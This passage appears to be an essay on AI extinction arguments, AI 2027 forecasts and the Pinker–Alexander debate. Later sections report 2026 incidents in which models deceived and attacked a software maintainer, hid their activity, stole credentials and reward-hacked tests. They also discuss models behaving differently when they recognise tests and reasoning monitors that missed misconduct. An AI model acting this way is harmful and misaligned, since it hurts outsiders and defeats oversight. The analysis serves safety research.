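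Yudkowsky and Soares present this scenario as one of many ways extinction could happen and don't expect events to follow it. They say the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it, just as anyone can tell that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. But people are sure the ice will melt because they have seen ice melt before, and they have no such experience with superintelligence.

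*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international treaty to halt work on large, general AI systems everywhere. The treaty might allow narrow ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It would limit unmonitored computing power to about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and ban research into more efficient methods, which would let people do more with fewer chips. Governments would have to be ready to destroy an illegal data centre by force if its owners ignored every warning. Steven Levy wrote in *Wired* that he found these proposals even less likely than "the idea that software will murder us all". They do follow from the book's claim that a single superintelligence anywhere would kill everybody, since a treaty that only most countries obeyed would not prevent that.

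### Sales and reviews

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, and within weeks it was on the *New York Times* bestseller lists for hardcover nonfiction and combined print and e-book nonfiction. Reviews were mixed. Tom Whipple of *The Times* found the argument credible and hoped it was wrong. *Booklist* called the book a "fire alarm", and *The Guardian* made it book of the day.

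In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a Scientology manual. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found it extremely readable but "fatally flawed", and thought people should focus on real problems such as climate change. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has his own worries about AI, wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that things were "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". Levy called the scenarios "too bizarre to be true" but admitted that he couldn't be sure.

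Some experts moved closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote that they had seen further ahead than he had and that he ought to change his views accordingly. But he did not accept every premise, and was about to debate Soares on the orthogonality thesis, which he called one of the crucial supports of their case.

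Yudkowsky and Soares explain in advance why people might not believe their warning. *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a discussion from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, quotes their passage on the *Titanic* and Chernobyl, where people could not believe in the disaster "even when the ship beneath their feet is taking on water". People also often believe in disasters that never come, and *The Guardian*'s reviewer recalled that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest. The reviewer added that somebody with that record could still be right this time.

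### The step that critics reject

Few critics deny that AI is grown. They most often reject the claim that training will almost certainly produce goals lethal to people. Adam Becker complained in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to make "an evidence-based scientific case". Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all human work, makes a more detailed attack in its essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The company has an obvious interest in AI development continuing, but its argument deserves an answer.

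Mechanize points out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and that companies keep giving it new tools. In Mechanize's view, the theory would most naturally predict that these systems would plot to kill everyone, yet people rarely, if ever, catch them doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to set this evidence aside because of a doubtful analogy with evolution. Engineers choose what a model learns from, test it along the way and train it again if they dislike what they see, whereas evolution had no aim and couldn't stop halfway to look at the results.

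Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in a passage Mechanize quotes, that language models are "noisy sources of evidence" about their own motives. Companies train a chatbot until it behaves in a friendly way, so we should expect it to be friendly whatever its goals are. The engineers' extra control helps only if they can tell which goal they have produced, and they can't tell that from the tests. Mechanize answers that a theory is unfalsifiable if no behaviour could count against it.

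Both have a point. A thousand polite conversations can't prove that a model would stay polite if it were so powerful that no one could stop it, and one clear failure is enough to show that training is unreliable. But good behaviour should still count as evidence. If models keep doing what their makers want as they become more capable and get more freedom, "vanishingly unlikely" becomes harder to defend, and Yudkowsky and Soares never say how much good behaviour it would take to change their minds. Evolution is their one example of a process that produced minds with unintended goals, and it is much better evidence that this can happen than that it nearly always does.

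Some of the book's opponents, including Ord and Bostrom, also don't assume that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence with almost any goal would have better uses for the Earth than leaving it to humans. This is persuasive if the machine cares nothing for people, but one that had picked up even a weak concern for them from human writing could probably spare them while giving up little.

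### How the authors built AI 2027

Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. They drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which hundreds of people in total played companies and governments, and on separate forecasts from the company FutureSearch.

AI 2027 bases its forecast first on computing power. It projects that the world's stock of AI chips will multiply by about 2.25 each year, or roughly tenfold by December 2027, with the leading companies taking an increasing share. It then estimates when AI will be able to do the work of the best programmers. One method extends a trend from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Another lists the abilities that AI would still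 lack once it had mastered the existing tests, with a guess at how long each would take to develop.

After that, AI begins to speed up AI research, as in Good's intelligence explosion. AI 2027 measures this with a multiplier. If AI multiplies the pace of research on better algorithms by four, a year's worth of progress takes three months. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of four in 2027 by running 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI programmer. The gain isn't larger because the programmers still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. A later model raises the multiplier to fifty, so a year's progress takes about a week.

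AI 2027 addresses an objection Thorstad had raised against Bostrom, that one slow stage can hold up a whole process. Its model includes the slow stage and still produces an intelligence explosion. But the multipliers in the model are AI 2027's own estimates, since nobody had yet run a lab where AIs did the research.

The story divides when OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their best model is deceiving them. In the "race" ending, they carry on for fear of a Chinese rival, and the AI designs its successor to be loyal to it. At first people benefit, as most diseases become curable and poverty ends. In mid-2030 the AI decides that people are in its way and kills them with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and keeps control, and power passes to a small group of technology executives and American officials. Alexander calls this result "technofeudalism"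 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

The detail in *AI 2027* makes its story more vivid but less probable. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said it is worth working through one specific scenario even if it is unlikely.

### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 uses the year 2027 because it was the mode of its authors' forecasts, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were later. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 15 percent, 2029 12 percent, 2030 10 percent, and spreads the other 43 percent over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, although she thinks there is an 80 percent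 chance that it is wrong, and her median is 2030.

Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*. They kept the earlier year, according to Astral Codex Ten, because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer was 2030. They were open about this, but they put 2027 in the title, and most people who hear of the forecast will reasonably assume that they expect the intelligence explosion that year. In January 2026 they had to correct news reports about their dates. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that they explained they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

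### Revisions up to late 2026

Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Around the new year, 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
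| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Later in 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April |

The rows are not all comparable because they don't all use the same milestone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group Kokotajlo leads, defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. This milestone comes before AGI and well before superintelligence. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported that Lifland's median forecast for it also moved, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

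The latest revision also changed the method. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that relying on METR's trend had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows how long a task AI must manage before it counts as an automated coder. They now prefer to work from uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In their simplest model, uplift minus one grows exponentially:

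*months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂ [(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]*

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 must then grow 19-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. But estimates of present uplift vary widely. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. The following table keeps Kokotajlo's target and doubling time.

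| Present uplift | Source of the estimate | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of the METR study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of the METR study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 |

If the five-month doubling continues, even the least favourable starting point adds only about two years to Kokotajlo's answer. Continued doubling is a less certain assumption than the starting point, and his evidence for it comes largely from the same staff surveys, which he thinks probably overstate uplift.

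Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead also compared the scenario with what had happened since, and judged that AI was progressing about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. They thought the early-2026 chapter on automated coding was very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter less so. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened. It also predicted that public attention to AI would rise, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, and they called that prediction their biggest error.

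Kokotajlo found it reassuring that METR's trend, uplift and company revenue all led to about the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person guessed the inputs for all three. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also concede that they may have unconsciously favoured what they already believed. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered his estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent.

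The three forecasters now say their dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible and that no government slows it down. A politician who quotes the dates as a prediction therefore leaves out a condition. The scoring covers the early chapters, which are about technology and business. AI could develop as the scenario describes until the end of 2027 without making it any more likely that the AI then deceives and kills everyone.

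### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker had doubted such stories since *Enlightenment Now* (2018). On 20 September 2026 Alexander, tired of being called paranoid, challenged him on X to a public debate. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", praised Alexander's integrity and repeated that most doom scenarios were preposterous. Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker published a much longer reply on 23 November.

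Pinker and Alexander disagree first about what intelligence is. Pinker thinks the pessimists treat it as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that his own argument does not require a single scale or an all-knowing machine. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans.

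Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions about AI. In a 2022 debate, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome simple mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he doubted that ChatGPT would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by the time Alexander wrote, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander added that abilities tend to rise together in both animals and people, and that the AI models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

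Alexander has clearly been closer to right than Pinker about the progress of AI, but he did less to answer the other half of Pinker's argument. Even a machine that reasons better than any scientist has to wait for the results of experiments, and being smarter than people doesn't necessarily make it able to overpower them.

Pinker's best-known argument is that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a desire for power. He has mocked people for "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* objected that he had missed the argument, and Russell's coffee robot indeed needs no such lust to resist being switched off. Alexander worries that training can give a machine goals its builders did not intend, because the machine generalises wrongly or finds shortcuts to its reward. Pinker is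 right about intelligence and ambition, and his point refutes the Hollywood version of the fear, but it leaves open what goals training does produce.

Pinker also thinks that engineers make technology safe as they develop it. In *Enlightenment Now* he wrote that AI, like any other technology, is "developed incrementally, designed to satisfy multiple conditions, tested before it is implemented". This describes aircraft and lifts well, but it depends on faults showing up in tests or in accidents that people survive. In the "race" ending, the AI passes its tests until it no longer needs to. Pinker's answer in November was partly that AI relies on people for its chips and electricity. Hollis Robbins (2026) judged the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, and gave this point to Pinker. She reports that Pinker regards the dependence as insurance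 against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand the machines the power themselves. The dependence is real today, but in the scenario the AI waits until 2030 because by then it has automated enough of the economy to survive without people. The dispute is therefore about whether people would let it get that far.

Pinker also objects to the kind of reasoning involved. In a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused the pessimists of building chains of abstract argument by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". His long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with the killing of humanity from *AI 2027* and points out that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal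 points", a phrase Robbins quotes. Carlsmith had said much the same about his own estimate.

The objection is strong against the scenario as a prediction, since every added detail makes it less likely. It is weaker against the general claim, because many different events could lead to the same outcome without the scenario's particular weapons or dates. Alexander also thinks it more likely than not that AI won't kill everyone, which is far from Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that it will.

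### What would settle it

Pinker and Alexander disagree partly about facts. The coming years should provide evidence on whether AI's abilities keep rising together, whether companies and armies let it run things without supervision, and whether testers catch unwanted goals before a system goes into use.

More of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. Alexander, arguing from the trend, grants that progress will level off eventually but sees "no compelling argument" for expecting this to happen just below human ability, so he wants sceptics to give one. Pinker wants people who predict an unprecedented event to establish each step in their argument. Alexander's demand is reasonable for the growth of capability, where there is a long record to extend. There is no such record of machines taking over, so Pinker is right to ask for more than a trend for that part of the argument.

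Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy. Robbins noticed that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Alexander favours limits on computing power, and Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies pay for the harm they cause. Someone who puts the risk at one in five and someone who puts it at one in a hundred might both vote for rules like these, though the first would give up much more to get them.

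In his September letter, Pinker suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions, and *AI 2027* makes many. He observed in late November that 2027 was about six weeks away. If the year passes without a superintelligence, that will count against the scenario's pace but much less against its authors' own forecasts, because their medians were already later than 2027 when they published it.

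## Have the AI systems built since borne these works out?

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 have borne out several of the more modest expectations in the standard sources. Some models have attacked other people's software to finish a task, and newer models more often recognise when they are being tested. These systems have given less support to the popular idea that a clever machine would take its orders too literally. The boldest claims are still untested, because nobody has seen an intelligence explosion or a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power.

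| Expectation | Who held it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will misread plain instructions | Russell, in his King Midas examples | Mostly contradicted, but models still game tests and graders |
| Machines will use harmful means to reach an ordinary goal | Omohundro, Bostrom, Russell | Supported |
| Machines will behave better when watched | Bostrom | Partly supported; a planned betrayal is untested |
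| AI will speed up AI research | Good, Bostrom, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Supported for parts of the work; an explosion is untested |
| Good conduct is hard to instil | Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares | Supported, though some training works better than they expected |

### Do machines misread plain instructions?

Today's language models seldom make the kind of mistake in Russell's example of a self-driving car that races to the airport at 180 miles an hour. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing what people usually mean by a request, including the conditions they leave unstated. This doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, because he expected a superintelligence to know what its makers meant and pursue a different goal anyway.

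A model can understand a goal without pursuing it, because it learns to do the two in different ways. It learns what people mean largely by predicting text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards results that a grader can check. If a model is asked to repair a program and rewarded when the program passes ten tests, it can earn the full reward by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, without fixing the fault. The model might correctly explain, if asked, that the programmer wanted a working program, but the reward depended only on the tests.

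Developers call this reward hacking, and the boat in Christian's book that circled for points was an early case. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Russell was therefore right that people reward the wrong thing, though AI systems understand people far better than his examples suggest.

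### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed data leaving one of their systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI was running a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find protected data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of them a model acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

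In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

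The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had also misconfigured some prompts, so Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it had to go beyond the exercise's limits to solve it. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.

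Willison is right that a sealed network would have prevented the incident, but internet access explains only how Mythos 5 could reach a stranger, not why it tried to deceive one. In some runs it behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly. The models also differed under broadly similar conditions, with Mythos 5 going out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count for Mythos 5. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summed up Anthropic's findings as "severe overreach and dishonesty".

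Anthropic had already found four similar incidents in its own security exercises, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. According to the prompts, these exercises had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In one exercise, Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish a software package and a phone number to get the address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider and published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

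The search for cryptocurrency is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to get money, but money would have helped with the goal it had. However, in these four incidents Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 did disguise what it had done, and one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI still concluded that the misconduct served the exercise. The evidence supports the expectation that machines will use harmful means, but gives no sign of a machine gathering power for a long-range plan of its own.

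At least one case has occurred outside a laboratory. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected a code change from an autonomous AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic cites it as a real-world warning in its summer 2026 survey of harmful behaviour by AI agents. The case shows that such behaviour is not confined to security exercises, though not how common it is.

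### Why knowing better did not stop the attack

In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* alongside a long technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which measured the gap between what a model can say about a goal and what it does. The researchers started with Mythos 5's own summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it about the situation.

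With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in all 25 runs, although it could have worked out from those facts that it should not. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Other models had the same gap, though its size depended on the question asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

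Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons were poor. It inferred from a file meant for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues called this a form of motivated reasoning because all the clearly invalid reasons they found favoured continuing the attack.

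They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. This would fit Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training favours persistence, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic, which could examine the training, found no single cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly encourage it.

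### Did newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they read its written reasoning to find out why.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
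| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

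The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but OpenAI's newer models attacked more often, as AISI had already reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Low scores can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mostly because it saw practical obstacles, and it might have attempted one against an easier target. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before the exercise ended, so its true rate may be higher than 8 percent.

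The size of the improvement depends heavily on the exercise. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's exercises, those two newer models attempted a delivery in 1 percent of runs or fewer. The two groups measured somewhat different acts, and Anthropic's exercise could not be solved within the rules. Still, a customer who saw only AISI's figures would get a much more favorable impression of the same models.

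### Do machines behave better when watched?

Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a machine that can tell when misbehaving is safe, which includes recognising when it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI finds its newer models can often recognise tests. A model that does so may give the answers its testers expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use.

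This makes the improvement in the Claude models hard to interpret. The newer ones attacked less, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 rarely did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test it had held back. Both causes could contribute, but AISI's researchers say that they cannot separate them.

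Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model correctly recognises that a network is simulated, it may attack because nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in most of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 percent may overstate what it would do to real people. But models also get this wrong, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model writes that its surroundings are fake.

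Anthropic's questioning of Mythos 5 about one of the earlier incidents gave more direct evidence that observation changes what a model reveals. The model was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. This is still far from concealing a plan for years, and in the AISI incident Mythos 5 was apparently trying to fool the project's maintainers, not the people testing it.

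The incidents also show a weakness in Bostrom's proposal to scan a machine for its first intention to deceive. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed its Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. A search for deceitful plans may find nothing if a model has reasoned its way to an excuse. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it was less sure the surroundings were simulated than it claimed, but Anthropic called this evidence weak.

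### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI already does some AI research. Anthropic had Claude train other models on its own to reduce failures such as deception and flattery, with public benchmarks to measure the results. Claude also reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in the company's search for further security incidents. Neither example amounts to the intelligence explosion that Good and Bostrom expected.

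The examples also don't show how much sooner the next model will arrive. The uplift estimates that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead weighed, from 1.04 to 4, are for software engineers, and faster coding may speed up research as a whole by much less.

As an invented example, suppose that AI makes coding three times as fast, and that coding used to take up a third of a project, with the rest spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to try. The project now takes 0.67 + 0.33 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.78 of the original time, so research as a whole is only about 1.3 times as fast.

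Bostrom expected the sharp rise only after a system contributed more to its own improvement than people did, so such a small gain would not refute him. In Anthropic's experiment, people still chose what Claude should improve. His forecast of an intelligence explosion remains untested until a lab reports that its models have passed that point.

### Is good conduct hard to instil?

Bostrom thought that giving a machine a simple goal would be much easier than making it care about people, partly because nobody can define words such as "harm" exactly. Developers have largely avoided that problem because language models learn the ordinary meanings of such words from text. It has been harder to get models to act on those meanings in situations their training did not cover.

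Anthropic studied older Claude models that had blackmailed engineers or sabotaged work in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved afterwards.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
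| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these explained examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the best examples resembling the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a separate audit. Direct practice on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such practice makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They had more success teaching models the reasons for good behaviour than showing them demonstrations of it. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs,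 cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

A related experiment supports one of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, that the same training examples are compatible with more than one set of values, but weakens their conclusion. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about how they should behave, and then gave them alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they had read. But developers chose the documents, so they had some control over which values the models adopted.

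Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test can have only a narrow effect. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, and Kutasov and colleagues report that its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

The July incident suggests even the better methods leave gaps. Anthropic had been using them to improve its safety training before it deployed Mythos 5 in June 2026, but the model still attacked a stranger's project during a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to such tasks than to direct questions.

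The expectation that good conduct would be hard to instil has therefore held up. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, calling it "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence's goals would match human values. If training could produce only narrow habits, a few million tokens of good advice would not have changed behaviour so widely. But these experiments measure only conduct, and a model might behave well for reasons that would not last if it became much more powerful.

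### What about systems far beyond human ability?

People could still stop every system in these tests. A maintainer read the malicious code and rejected it, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A machine far better than people at programming and persuasion might get past a careful reader, but nobody can test this because no such machine exists.

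Present trends don't help much with forecasting, because they can support either pessimism or optimism. Attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across OpenAI's three models, then fell in the later Claude models. The tests are also unreliable for present systems. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe, because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution. It considers designing tests that predict everyday behaviour an open research problem.

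People might no longer be able to correct a superintelligence, which is the difference from these models that matters most to Bostrom's argument. Greater ability might help it understand and keep to the limits people set, but it might also help it find excuses for breaking them that no human could see through.

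## How did the claim move from books into the news and politics?

The claim that superintelligence could be catastrophic reached the public mainly through people whom journalists already wanted to quote. In 2014 these were celebrities from outside AI, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In 2023 they were some of the field's most honoured scientists and the heads of its leading companies, and in September 2026 they were company employees. The argument also became shorter, going from a book of more than 300 pages to a single sentence and then to a few posts on X, so readers had less reasoning to judge and had to rely more on the speaker. Even so, in the two largest counts of AI news, which cover 2022 to 2024, catastrophe made up only a small share of coverage.

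### Famous readers, 2014 and 2015

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek timed their April 2014 article to the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer. They did not rely on Bostrom's book, which came out that summer. They imagined a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. *The Independent* reprinted the article on 1 May with Hawking's name in the headline. Many later accounts credit him alone, although Russell was the only one of the four working in AI.

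Musk relied on Bostrom. In early August 2014 he told his Twitter followers that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". About two weeks later the book was on the *New York Times* list. Musk may well have helped put it there, though the timing alone can't prove it. When the BBC asked Hawking in December about new software for his speech machine, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates wrote on Reddit in January 2015 that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

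None of these three had worked as an AI researcher. *Exploring Expanding Expertise* (2019), by the sociologist Vassilis Galanos, examines prestigious commentators who called AI an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. Their fame in physics or business drew attention to their views on a subject they knew mostly from reading.

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published its first open letter in the same month as Gates's comment. The signatories, who included many leading AI researchers, asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and attached a list of research questions that cited Bostrom among many others. The letter was much milder than the headlines and did not mention extinction. Its practical result was a $10 million donation from Musk to the institute for grants.

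### Two statements in 2023

The institute's second famous letter, in March 2023, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked whether people should risk losing "control of our civilization". Fortune (2023) counted 1,100 prominent signatories at the start, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed.

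This letter supported its opening claim, that advanced AI can pose profound risks, with a footnote listing the standard sources by Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark, Christian and Carlsmith. The footnote also listed a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the biases and costs of large language models. All four publicly objected that the letter buried its sensible proposals under fearmongering and hype. A reader who saw only the footnote would have thought they supported the letter. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

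On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no argument, forecast or citation. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The signers included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

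The statement was short, which made it easy to sign and repeat. People who disagreed about how AI might cause extinction, how likely that was and what to do about it could all sign it. Politicians found it more useful than the books because they could quote all of it in a speech.

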